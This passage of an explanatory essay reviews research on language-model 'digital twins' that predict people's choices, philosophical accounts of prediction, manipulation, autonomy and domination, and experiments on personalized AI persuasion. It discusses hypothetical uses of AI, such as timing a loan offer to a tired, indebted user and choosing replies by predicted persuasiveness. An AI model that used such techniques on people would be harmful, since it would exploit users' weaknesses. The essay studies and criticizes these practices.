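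- **Stereotyping.** The answers of twins with the full record were closer to those of demographics-only twins than to those of the real people.
- **Uneven accuracy.** The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views.
- **Ideological bias.** The twins' answers were more accepting of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts' answers, for example, and treated targeted advertising as less intrusive.
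- **Excess rationality.** The twins often gave the correct or most logical answer where people did not.

In the study by Park and colleagues, adding interviews and surveys roughly halved several similar distortions, including the lack of variation, but did not reduce the excess rationality.

An average score can hide these problems, because most people are fairly close to average. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models complete a 60-question personality test as each person. In one setup, GPT-4's average error on openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a typical population. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter.

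The median user in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5 for openness, so a model that rates everyone as open-minded will usually be close. Two smaller models had an average error of 0.47 without reading any posts. The sample is small, and current systems may do better than these older models.

Unusual people are harder to predict, which gives them some protection from companies that want to exploit the predictions. But they are also more likely to get an offer, a price or a warning that would suit someone else.

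### Choices are harder to predict than opinions

Sellers need to predict what people do, and digital twins have been worse at this than at predicting opinions. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) tested twins on questions about hypothetical purchases from the Twin-2K-500 survey, such as whether a person would buy a 30-pack of juice pouches for $9.43. Participants answered in two rounds, and their own answers agreed 85% of the time. Given a person's whole survey history, a small OpenAI model matched 57% of the answers from one round and 56% from the other, where a coin toss would match 50%. Larger models given the same history did not do reliably better.

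Language models probably mispredict people partly because the models are too rational. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave digital twins classic tests of human error. In a vaccination scenario, roughly 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but twins from five models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. In another test, people see an arbitrary number before estimating how many countries Africa has, and the number pulls their estimates toward it. Several of the models gave the correct answer, 54. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 such effects, and the other models reproduced between five and seven.

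Manipulation exploits mistakes like these, so a twin that doesn't make them is a poor guide to a person's weak points. A system trained on people's actual behavior need not have this limitation. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which was trained on 10.7 million choices from psychology experiments. This training improved its predictions even for kinds of task it had not trained on. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger collection that Centaur's developers have since assembled with many collaborators, containing 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people.

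Training language models to be helpful assistants consistently made them worse at predicting people's choices, and in the Qwen family the decline was larger in newer generations. Before this training, the underlying models kept getting better at it. A chatbot may therefore predict people less accurately than the model it was made from, and its developer could train that underlying model for prediction instead.

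Binz and colleagues also added facts about each participant to the prompt, including age, nationality, education, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results. This made practically no difference to predictions of their choices. But these facts don't record the person's behavior. Asano and colleagues found that a person's choices in one task did improve predictions of their choices in another.

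Critics dispute what Centaur's accuracy means. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) argues that Centaur models behavior but not the thinking behind it. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2026) questions whether it understands the tasks or relies on superficial statistical cues, and argues that it is fundamentally limited in how it handles instructions. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur as a stand-in for a human participant. Centaur predicted a person's next choice well when it had the person's real earlier choices, but its behavior drifted away from people's when it had to generate a whole session by itself.

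Some of these objections matter more to psychologists than to companies. A shop forecasting a customer's next purchase may not care whether its model captures the customer's reasoning, and it has data on the customer's real earlier purchases. A model that relies on superficial cues would be a bigger problem for the shop, because its forecasts could fail when circumstances change.

### Why the results conflict

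Personal data raised accuracy by more than 12 percentage points in Park and colleagues' attitude survey, but barely raised it in Peng and colleagues' studies. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit. The two teams also used different language models, although newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 when Peng and colleagues tried them.

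A more likely explanation is how closely the personal data relate to the question. The interviews covered politics, family and work, and so did much of the attitude survey. The 19 new studies asked about situations that the participants' records often barely covered. Ahn and colleagues found a similar difference among the questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice. The twins' predictions of question-specific differences accounted for 13.4% of the variation in deviations on questions about support for policies, compared with 0.4% on other questions, even though people's answers to both kinds contained about as much stable variation for a system to predict.

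Using relevant data about a person can matter more than using a lot of it. Deng and colleagues used software to search the survey history for answers relevant to shopping, and it selected seven questions about restraint in spending and a taste for uncommon brands. With only those answers and some rules for applying them, the small model matched about 62% of purchase decisions, up from about 57% with the whole history. Zhang and Ma likewise found that a subset of answers related to personality predicted personality nearly as well as all the answers they had.

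This may also explain the strongest correlation in any of these studies. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey, using more than 900 answers per person from a single year, and tested them on 183 other questions from the survey. The best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times Peng and colleagues' average. The best accuracy, 78.8% with partial credit, was only four points higher than in Peng and colleagues' study. People's answers about their jobs and households are probably good predictors of their other answers on those topics.

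A person's opinions tend to be related, so their view on one policy can help predict their view on another. A decision to buy juice, however, can depend on what is already in the fridge.

### Predicting how a life turns out

Forecasts of major life events have been weaker still. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge. In it, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes when a child was 15, including the child's school grades, eviction and whether a caregiver had lost a job. They had nearly 13,000 variables on about 4,200 American families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best models accounted for about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, but only about 5% in the other four outcomes. These models did only slightly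 better than a regression with four variables.

Those methods predate current language models, but a better algorithm might not have helped much. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) and concluded that some error comes from events after the last survey and from circumstances that no survey had recorded. Richer data could reduce the error from unrecorded circumstances. In 2025 Verhagen and colleagues turned Dutch population records into written life histories that a language model can read, but their paper does not establish how much this improves forecasts.

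Most commercial forecasts look ahead by minutes or weeks, so the difficulty of predicting a whole life gives people little protection from them.

### What platforms may be able to predict

The academic tests mostly use what volunteers told researchers or did in experiments. A video service or an online shop may have years of records of a person's viewing, searches and purchases. Kinzinger and Hartmann note that less is known about twins built from data that companies already hold, and their German survey is only a substitute for such data. To calculate a platform's normalized accuracy, outsiders would need its forecasts, its records of what people did next and a measure of how consistently people repeat their choices. They would also need to know how often a simple guess, such as the most popular video, would have been right.

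Platforms should do better than the twins because they predict the same kinds of choice repeatedly, often learn within seconds whether a prediction was right, and can learn from the same person's past choices. In the analysis by Ahn and colleagues, a person's earlier answer to the same question captured nearly six times as much of what was specific to that person as the twins did. Park and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use can accurately predict their later behavior.

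Predicting what someone will do next is still easier than predicting how they would respond to each of two messages, which a company needs to do to choose between them. A platform can check whether a customer who received a reminder renewed a subscription, but it can't observe what the same customer would have done at that moment if offered a discount instead. To test its predictions of responses, it has to assign messages at random to many customers and compare the groups. This measures how well the predictions work on average but can't confirm any single one.

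## What autonomy means when a person's choices can be forecast

An old friend can often guess what someone will order at a restaurant, and hardly anyone minds. The friend guesses correctly because they know what the person likes, and the person orders the dish because they like it. The friend's knowledge plays no part in the choice. If the person wanted something else that evening, they would order it, and the friend would be wrong.

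A person can be predictable and still choose freely. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Michael Scriven (1965) accepts that others can predict both a compulsive person and a rational, benevolent one. The compulsive person is predictable because an urge overrides their reasons, and the benevolent person because they consistently act on theirs. Unpredictability isn't evidence of freedom either, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable without being free.

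The case would look different if the friend could foresee every choice, or if the friend acted on the guess, say by persuading the waiter to hide the rest of the menu. Philosophers argued about perfect prediction in the 1960s, and their debate also helps explain what companies can do with imperfect forecasts.

### Can someone defy every prediction?

Scriven imagined a person who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option they get. Suppose taking a loan is worth 10 points to a borrower, refusing it is worth 7, and proving the predictor wrong adds 5. If the prediction is that they will take the loan, taking it is worth 10 points and refusing is worth 12, so they refuse. If the prediction is that they will refuse, taking the loan is worth 15 points and refusing is worth 7, so they take it. If proving the predictor wrong added only 2 points, they would take the loan whatever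 the prediction.

Such a person can falsify a prediction they have heard, but Scriven made the bolder claim that they can do it without hearing the prediction. In his argument, the borrower has all the information that the predictor has, and enough time and skill to work out what it implies. If it implied that they would take the loan, they would work this out and refuse. But true information can't imply something false, so it can't imply that they will take the loan. The same reasoning rules out a prediction that they will refuse. Scriven concluded that the predictor has no rational basis for any prediction, however much they know about the borrower. He distinguished this from making a prediction and keeping it secret.

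Scriven devised an experiment to answer the objection that people would have to do what we predicted if we really knew everything about them. Anyone can try it. One person guesses aloud whether another will turn their head left or right, and the second person turns it the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess has matched is 1 in 1,024, so the second person has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that an all-knowing predictor would have announced.

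In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's argument rests on an unstated premise, that the predictor and the borrower can both finish their calculations. They saw no reason to believe it. The predictor has to work through the borrower's calculation to forecast the choice, and the borrower has to work through the predictor's to defy the forecast, so how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other can do. If only the predictor finishes, the borrower never learns the prediction and it comes true, while if only the borrower finishes, the predictor has to guess.

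Lewis and Richardson accepted that for any given predictor there could be some person able to elude it, but it does not follow that one person could elude every predictor. Giving the borrower unlimited time would not fix the argument, because a predictor that also had unlimited time could keep up, and neither would ever stop calculating.

A bank would have a large advantage over a customer who tried to be unpredictable. The customer doesn't know what the bank's records contain and can't rerun its software, so they fail Scriven's conditions for being unpredictable. They could toss a coin, which would limit the bank to being right half the time, but then they would no longer be making their own financial decisions. Scriven also advised a predictor with secret knowledge to save it until there was a great deal to gain, because each use gives the other side a chance to notice.

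### Predictors inside and outside a person's world

*Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) describes a device that behaves like Scriven's borrower. Its green button lights a red bulb, and its red button lights a green one. A demon who knows everything about the universe must forecast which bulb will light and announce the forecast by pressing the button of that color. The demon is always wrong, but someone who knows which button the demon will press, and doesn't press either button themselves, can forecast the bulb correctly every time.

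Syrakos thinks that an explanation Rummens and Cuypers gave in 2010 is mostly correct. They distinguished predictors who are outside the world they predict and don't interact with it from predictors inside it, whose forecasts can affect what happens next. If fixed laws govern the world, an outside predictor who knows those laws and the starting conditions can always be right, but an inside predictor can be right only if the forecast still comes true after any effect it has on events.

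Let *p* be the forecast and *f*(*p*) be what the person does given that forecast. The forecast is correct only if *f*(*p*) = *p*. No forecast is correct for someone who always does the opposite of what they hear, and every forecast is correct for someone who always goes along with it. If the forecast has no effect on the person, they make the same choice whatever *p* is, so exactly one forecast is correct.

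The equation applies to crowds as well. Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish a forecast that is still exactly right after voters have reacted to it. Suppose some voters like to back a winner, so that a candidate's share is 42% plus a fifth of the share the pollster announces. If the pollster announces 52.5%, she gets 52.5%, because a fifth of 52.5 is 10.5. Scriven pointed out that this fails when voters react abruptly. Suppose a candidate has 52% support, but 4% of the electorate would desert her if a poll showed her winning. Forecasting a win would cut her support to 48%, and forecasting a loss would leave it at 52%, so either forecast would be wrong.

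None of this settles whether people have free will. The ability to defy a forecast doesn't prove it, since two light bulbs can do the same. Syrakos believes that fixed laws of nature would rule out free will whether or not anyone made a forecast, so someone who finds that worrying has no extra reason to worry about a company's software. The software matters because its owner is part of the same world as the person and can choose whether the person hears the forecast.

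### Revealed and concealed forecasts

A person who is told of a prediction about their choice can consider it before choosing. A customer who hears that they will probably renew a subscription can ask why the company expects this, notice that they haven't used the service since March, and cancel. If the company conceals the prediction, the customer may still cancel by chance or for other reasons, but they can't cancel in response to the prediction, however strongly they would object to it.

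Few people are as contrary as Scriven's borrower. Most would go along with a prediction they were shown if it suited them, and resist it if they had a reason to, for example because the forecaster stood to profit. When a company conceals its forecast, they lose the chance to decide whether to go along with it or resist it.

Revealing a forecast to people doesn't always give them control over their choices. A system may be able to predict how someone would respond to each of several announcements, then make the one most likely to produce the behavior its operator wants. Suppose a gym's app tells a stubborn member that they will probably skip tomorrow's class, because it has forecast that hearing this will make them go. If the member goes to prove the app wrong, they do what it actually predicted. For the member to be in control, the gym would have to reveal the forecast it is using and what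 it is trying to achieve. Experiments are needed to find out how much even that would help.

### One forecast, four uses

So far the forecast has mostly been harmless. Comparing different uses of the same forecast helps show when acting on it wrongs somebody. The company's software forecasts that Ana, the sleepless chatbot user who is behind on the rent, would accept a loan at 30% interest if she saw one tonight. Four things could happen next.

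- The company stores the forecast, and nobody ever uses it.
- The chatbot tells Ana about the forecast before she decides anything.
- The software uses the forecast to select what she sees, so that she gets three loan offers and no mention of a free debt adviser.
- The software holds the loan offer back until her messages suggest that she is worn out, and then shows it.

Most people will feel that the timed offer is worse than the stored forecast. Philosophers have given several explanations of why, and these lead to different conclusions about the cases in between.

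### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. The influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. The weaknesses include mental shortcuts that nearly everyone uses, such as following the crowd, and personal vulnerabilities, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

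On this view, manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion because those two are usually out in the open. People who give in to a threat know why they gave in, while people who discover they were manipulated find that they had misunderstood their own motives, and feel played. Susser and colleagues locate the harm in the process of deciding, which means that manipulation does some harm even when it leaves people better off. They cite the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. They allow that a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm, as it might if manipulating someone were the only way to save their life.

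The timed loan offer fits the definition well. Susser and colleagues describe a close parallel, in which a psychiatrist advertises to people who seem depressed, only at the times of day when they probably feel worst. The stored forecast does not fit, because it influences nobody. If the company tells Ana the forecast, it influences her openly, unless it is using the gym's trick. The selection of offers may or may not fit. Software that hides meat dishes from a vegetarian exploits no weakness. But if the company leaves out the debt adviser because it expects Ana to take the first thing that looks like a way out, it is exploiting a weakness, and she can't easily notice an option that never appeared.

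It would be hard to prove that the timing changed Ana's mind, since she might have taken the loan at noon. Susser and colleagues give two answers in their longer article on the subject. The first is that manipulation interferes with how someone decides, so it can occur even if they would have made the same choice anyway. The second is that critics should judge the practice by whether the company tried to hide what it was doing, whether it aimed at a weakness, and how closely it targeted the individual. A failed attempt would still count, which matters when forecasts are as unreliable as many of today's, because a company that wrongly judges Ana to be exhausted has still tried to exploit exhaustion.

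The most contested part of the definition is the requirement that the influence be hidden. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, and think it can be done openly, as with an obvious guilt trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at hidden influence. They argue that once people know what someone is trying to do, that knowledge becomes part of their decision like any other fact.

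This reply works better for some cases than others. Uber's app has urged drivers who were about to log off to keep going, with messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" Drivers may not realize that the target is arbitrary and that the message exploits a common preoccupation with reaching goals. Discovering what was hidden might make the message less effective. But suppose the chatbot told Ana that it was showing her the loan at 1 a.m. because tired people accept more often. Nothing would be hidden, but she would be just as tired and just as short of money. Knowing about a weakness does not always remove it. The rival definition handles this case better, although it has trouble with a charity appeal that moves people to tears over something that deserves them. It seems that concealment makes exploitation worse and harder to resist, but that exploiting someone can be wrong without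 it. Legal definitions of manipulation differ from both of these.

### Reasons a person can stand behind

Another approach starts from what makes a choice a person's own. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) combines two theories. One, by the philosopher John Christman, requires competence and authenticity. Competence includes being able to reflect on one's values and act on them. Authenticity means that people would not feel alienated from their values if they reflected at length on them and on how they came to hold them.

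Marina Oshana objects that a person can pass both tests and still not govern their own life. Her example is a wife who gladly accepts having no say in important family decisions and lacks the skills or connections to change her situation. The wife endorses her life on reflection, but others control it. Oshana concludes that autonomy also depends on a person's circumstances, including some financial independence and a real range of options. Without choosing between the theories, Rubel and colleagues treat authenticity as evidence that someone governs their own life. They count damage to either the person's reasoning or their circumstances as a harm to autonomy.

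This suggests testing the timed offer by asking how Ana would respond if she later learned exactly how the loan reached her. She might say that she needed the money, had compared the rates and would do the same again, or that she would never have agreed to it in the morning. The second answer is evidence that the choice was not fully hers, whether or not the company hid its methods. Much helpful personalization passes the same test. Someone who learned that an app had timed a medication reminder for when they were most likely to act on it would probably be grateful.

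The approach also covers open influence that wears people down. In *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) discuss a method that the writer Nir Eyal recommends for keeping people engaged with an app. A trigger, such as a notification, prompts the user to act in the hope of a reward. The rewards vary unpredictably, and the user then invests something in the app that brings them back. The language app Duolingo, for example, sends notifications that sometimes try to make users feel guilty. Rubel and colleagues argue that such techniques, though plainly visible, can create an artificial dependency and make a user's choices less authentic.

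When a system selects which offers a person sees, the person's options matter as well as their reasons. In *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, Danaher (2019) takes three conditions for autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz: enough rationality to plan, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Danaher doubts that everyday digital tools do much damage to rationality, since using them presupposes that a person has goals to pursue, and he is more interested in how they affect options and independence. He thinks a tool clearly supports autonomy when it carries out a preference the user has stated, but much less clearly when it predicts what the user will want and selects options accordingly.

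Selecting options for someone isn't bad in itself. Danaher notes that too many choices can leave people unable to decide, and he wrote his chapter using an app that blocked more distracting ones. He chose that restriction himself and could say what it was for, whereas Ana has not chosen hers. Counting options is also a poor way to judge whether the range is adequate. Three loans are more options than one loan and a debt adviser, but they leave her with only one way to deal with the rent.

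A system might shape the values by which people later judge it, which is a difficulty for any test of this kind. If a chatbot spent years encouraging Ana to think of borrowing as normal and advice as embarrassing, she might look back on the loan and approve of it. That is speculative, but Oshana's example shows why it would be a problem. A person's approval is weaker evidence when the company has helped form their values. Telling Ana the forecast could also have a small effect of this sort. It would usually give her more to reason with, but a person who is repeatedly told they will fail may stop considering the alternatives.

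### Power that nobody has used yet

Neither approach gives much reason to object to the stored forecast, but the theory of domination does. Rubel and colleagues take the theory from the philosopher Philip Pettit and illustrate it with a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He always gives it, so nobody ever interferes with her, but she is still not free because her vote depends on his staying in a good mood. On this view, people are free only if others cannot interfere with them at will, whether those others are friendly or hostile.

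A second example from Rubel and colleagues is policing. Between 2004 and 2012, New York police stopped people in the street more than 4.4 million times. A single stop usually took little time, and 98.5% of the searches for weapons found none. Rubel and colleagues argue that the greater loss of freedom was that residents, especially Black and Hispanic residents, had to live knowing that the police could stop them more or less at whim.

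A similar complaint applies to companies that know people's weak points. Facebook called the 2017 report about advertising to insecure teenagers misleading, and said that it did not use their moods to target advertisements. According to Susser and colleagues, Facebook did not deny that it could. If it could, the teenagers were relying on a company policy that Facebook could change.

If the company can open and use the stored forecast whenever it likes, Ana relies on its goodwill, even if it never uses the forecast. She relies on that goodwill much less if the company has deleted the forecast or would face an unavoidable penalty for using it. Telling her about the forecast doesn't reduce the company's power, although it may prompt her to leave. Showing her helpful offers isn't enough to make her free, because the company could replace today's debt adviser with a loan tomorrow.

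Close friends and spouses also know how to exploit each other, so critics could object that this argument would condemn those relationships too. But friends are vulnerable to each other in return, and a person can usually see what a friend is doing and walk away. The amount of power also depends on how good the forecast is. The digital twins that Deng and colleagues tested, for example, predicted purchases only somewhat better than a coin toss, and a forecast that weak gives a company little power over any one person. The complaint becomes more serious as forecasts improve and as people come to depend on the systems that make them. It also calls for a different remedy, since good behavior by the company would satisfy the other accounts but not this one.

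### Forecasts that make themselves true

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the problem often begins with the prediction itself. *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a conversation about her book of that name, discusses her claim that predictions in public life are often "power plays in disguise". When a technology executive announces that everyone will soon use AI for everything, she argues, the aim is to get people to buy AI and so bring that future about.

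Her main example about individuals is a job applicant whom screening software rates as unemployable. Many employers use similar software trained on similar data, so they all reject the applicant, who stays unemployed. The software then appears to have been right. Suppose it rejects 100 people, 60 of whom would have done the job well. If nobody hires any of them, the records will show 100 correct predictions.

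The University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI* lists, as one of the book's theses, that predictions about humans tend to fulfill themselves. Scriven's borrower shows that they can also defeat themselves, depending on whose behavior the forecast changes. Ana can defy a revealed prediction that she will take a loan, because the outcome depends on her own choice. Véliz encourages people to treat predictions as invitations to defiance, which is good advice for Ana. It is of little use to the job applicant, even one who knows exactly what the software predicted, because the outcome depends on employers who believe the prediction.

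Véliz also proposes a limit on what anyone may predict. She accepts forecasts about populations, which are important for public health and supply chains. She opposes forecasts about individuals when they are used to decide who gets a job or a grant. She objects even more to their use in criminal justice, because there a prediction works as a verdict on something the person hasn't done.

*Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review in The Philosopher, questions the book's opening claim that statements about the future are neither true nor false, since two plus two will surely still equal four tomorrow. Véliz's objection to the hiring software doesn't depend on that claim. A harder problem for her objection is that employers have to choose among applicants somehow, and an interviewer's hunch is a prediction too. But the software can repeat the same mistake across employers.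 When one interviewer wrongly rejects an applicant, another employer may hire them and discover the mistake. If every employer relies on the same mistaken software, they may all reject the applicant, leaving no employer to discover that the prediction was wrong.

Similarly, if Ana sees only loans, she is more likely to take one, and if she does, the company will record a successful forecast. A platform that measures its accuracy on choices it has narrowed will therefore tend to overestimate how well it knows its users. Véliz would object to how the company got the stored forecast. In a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, she argues that companies would be less interested in watching people if they weren't trying to predict their lives.

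| What might be wrong | Forecast stored, never used | Forecast told to Ana | Forecast selects what she sees | Forecast times the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden exploitation of a weakness | Nothing, as it influences nobody | Nothing, unless the announcement is a trick | Wrong if it exploits a weakness she can't see | Wrong |
| Loss of reasons and options she would endorse | Nothing | Usually nothing, and it may help her | Wrong if it removes an option she would want | Wrong if she would disown the choice |
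| Domination | Wrong if the company could use it at will | The company keeps its power | Wrong even if the selection is kind | Wrong |
| Power to make forecasts come true | The surveillance behind it | It may discourage her | It can produce the choice it forecast | It can produce the choice it forecast |

Philosophers with different views of autonomy all object to the timed offer, so a safeguard against it does not have to wait for them to settle on one view. They disagree about the stored forecast. Someone who cares only about manipulation can let companies keep any forecast and regulate how they use it, while someone who cares about domination will want limits on keeping forecasts.

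### Haven't advertisers always done this?

A skeptic could accept all of these objections and still deny that they have much to do with AI, because salespeople have always looked for customers in a weak moment and shops put sweets beside the till. In 1957, Vance Packard accused the advertising industry of exploiting people's hidden weaknesses. Danaher rejects this reply, arguing that algorithmic tools threaten autonomy in some distinctive ways, though he stresses that they can also promote it.

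Susser and colleagues point out that a billboard or television advertisement mostly has to exploit weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, while an online system can target the weaknesses of one person. The system can also learn from how that person responds and choose when to send a message, whereas a billboard reaches people only when they drive past. An old-fashioned salesman could do all of this too, but only with one customer at a time, and the customer could see him doing it.

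A company can profit from a forecast that is wrong about most people. The skeptic has a better point about accuracy, since digital twins often capture little of what distinguishes one person from another, and an advertiser who claims to know Ana's particular weakness may be exaggerating. But suppose that 4 in 100 people accept a loan offered at a random time, and 5 in 100 accept when software classifies them as worn out. The software is a poor guide to what any one of them will do, since 95 in 100 still refuse, but across a million people the timing produces 10,000 extra loans, each to someone who might have refused at another time.

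The skeptic is also right that a practice doesn't become wrong by being new. If it is wrong for software to wait until Ana is exhausted, it was wrong for a salesman to do it on her doorstep. Susser and colleagues accept this but draw the opposite conclusion from the skeptic's. They argue that having long put up with manipulative advertising is no reason to go on doing so.

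## Whether knowing a person makes an AI system more persuasive

A shop that can afford to message only some of its customers should choose the ones a message is most likely to sway, who are not always the ones most likely to buy. Suppose customer A has a 90% chance of buying with or without a message, while a message raises customer B's chance from 10% to 30%. A system that is good at forecasting purchases will pick A, even though only a message to B would make a purchase more likely.

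What matters to the persuader is the effect of the message on the choice:

*effect = P(choice with the message) − P(choice without the message)*

The effect is 0 for A and 20 percentage points for B. Estimating this effect is response prediction, and a system can be useless at it even if it forecasts choices well. With 100 customers like A and 100 like B, the shop can expect 100 sales if it messages nobody or only the As, and 120 if it messages only the Bs. But in its records, 90% of the As it messaged will have bought something, compared with 30% of the Bs, so a manager who judged the software by sales per message would keep messaging the As.

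The shop must also choose what to say to B. Suppose that half of the customers like B have a 30% chance of buying if they get an argument about price and a 25% chance if they get one about quality. For the other half, these percentages are reversed. If the shop sends everyone the price argument, 27.5% will buy. If it always picks the better argument for each customer, 30% will, and if it picks correctly six times in ten, 28% will. In this invented case, sending any message adds 17.5 percentage points. Perfect knowledge of each customer adds another 2.5, while knowledge that lets the shop pick correctly six times in ten adds 0.5.

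An AI system could be very persuasive even if knowing the person contributed little. Measuring that contribution requires comparing the same system with and without the personal data. Many of the best-known results come from other comparisons.

### Messages written to fit a profile

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether personalizing messages makes them more persuasive. In four studies with 1,788 people in total, they compared messages ChatGPT wrote to match the reader's psychological profile with messages it wrote for no one in particular. The matched messages had more influence, and the difference was statistically significant. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but statistical significance doesn't measure how large the difference was.

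*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a similar result for ten political advertisements that had run on Facebook in Britain. A language model scored how well each would appeal to people who are open to new experiences. In one study of 440 readers and another of 804, readers tended to find an advertisement more persuasive the closer its score was to their own openness. But people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their minds.

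Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts of the University of Oxford found no gain in persuasiveness when a language model tailored political messages to people's demographic attributes. Teeny and Matz, who worked on the ChatGPT study, warned against treating this result as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and had already suggested that their result might be a lower bound on what such systems can do.

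A tailored message can also be wrong for the person who reads it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested such mismatches in two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants. Each person read six social media posts for cancer charities and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone who differed from the reader on all four. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts each person saw, and people wrote the other half.

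In the first experiment, correctly personalized appeals raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly personalized appeals raised less. In the second, correctly personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly personalized ones. The gain from correct personalization over generic posts was about a quarter of a cent per post.

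Readers' ratings were more consistent. In both experiments, readers rated GPT-4.5's wrongly personalized posts as less persuasive than its generic ones, and its correctly personalized posts as no more persuasive than generic ones. On a seven-point scale, the second experiment's averages were 4.55 for wrong, 4.94 for generic and 4.93 for correct. Wrong profiles are common enough for this to matter. Given people's ChatGPT histories, for example, Llama labeled half of the women as men.

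### A debate opponent with personal data

The most quoted figure on personalized persuasion comes from a study of live debates. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had participants debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the human and AI opponents basic personal information about the participant. The preprint covers 820 people, and the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 covers 900. The published version's main result is that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time, an 81.2% increase in the odds of higher agreement after the debate.

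The 64.4% and 81% figures both compare GPT-4 that had the participant's information with human opponents who did not. The 64.4% excludes cases in which the two were equally persuasive. Both figures express the same result, since winning 64.4% of the time means odds of 64.4 to 35.6, or about 1.81 to 1, which is 81% above even odds.

Neither number isolates the effect of personalization, because both the opponent and the information changed. In the preprint, GPT-4 without personal information raised the odds by 21.3% over human opponents, a difference that could easily be chance, and GPT-4 with it raised them by 81.7%. The ratio of these odds (1.817 / 1.213) suggests that the information increased GPT-4's odds by about 50%. This estimate is imprecise, since the confidence interval for the 81.7% figure runs from 26.3% to 161.4%. Human debaters who received the same information did no better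 than those who didn't.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader working without personal data, which makes personalization look much more powerful than the experiment showed. A much smaller experiment, *Tailored Truths* (2025), found that chatbots using personal information in a debate persuaded people less than fixed written arguments did. Chatbots that combined personal information with statistics did better than either. Neither finding is secure, because the experiment had only 33 participants.

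### The largest experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, enough to measure small effects. Participants talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and measured participants' agreement with it on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. Control groups had no persuasive conversation.

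Without personalization, the conversations moved people 8.5 points toward the position. Personalization added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The effect is real, but it is only about a twentieth of what the models achieved without it. Other changes made more difference:

| Change to the system | Added persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Giving it information about the person | 0.43 |
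| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing its replies with a model trained on persuasion: open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing its replies with a model trained on persuasion: leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The researchers tried personalization in three ways. In the simplest, they put the person's starting opinion, and their explanation of it, in the model's prompt. In the second, they trained the model on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts, such as age, gender and party affiliation. In the third, they used the same information to choose between possible replies. None of the three increased persuasion by more than one point.

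The chatbot chose its replies by predicting how the person would respond. At each turn it drafted at least 12 replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, estimated how much each one would persuade the person, and the chatbot sent the reply with the highest score. Even without a profile of the person, this model could use the conversation so far. The small effect of personalization therefore means that a profile added little to what the models could already do with the conversation, not that predicting people's responses is useless.

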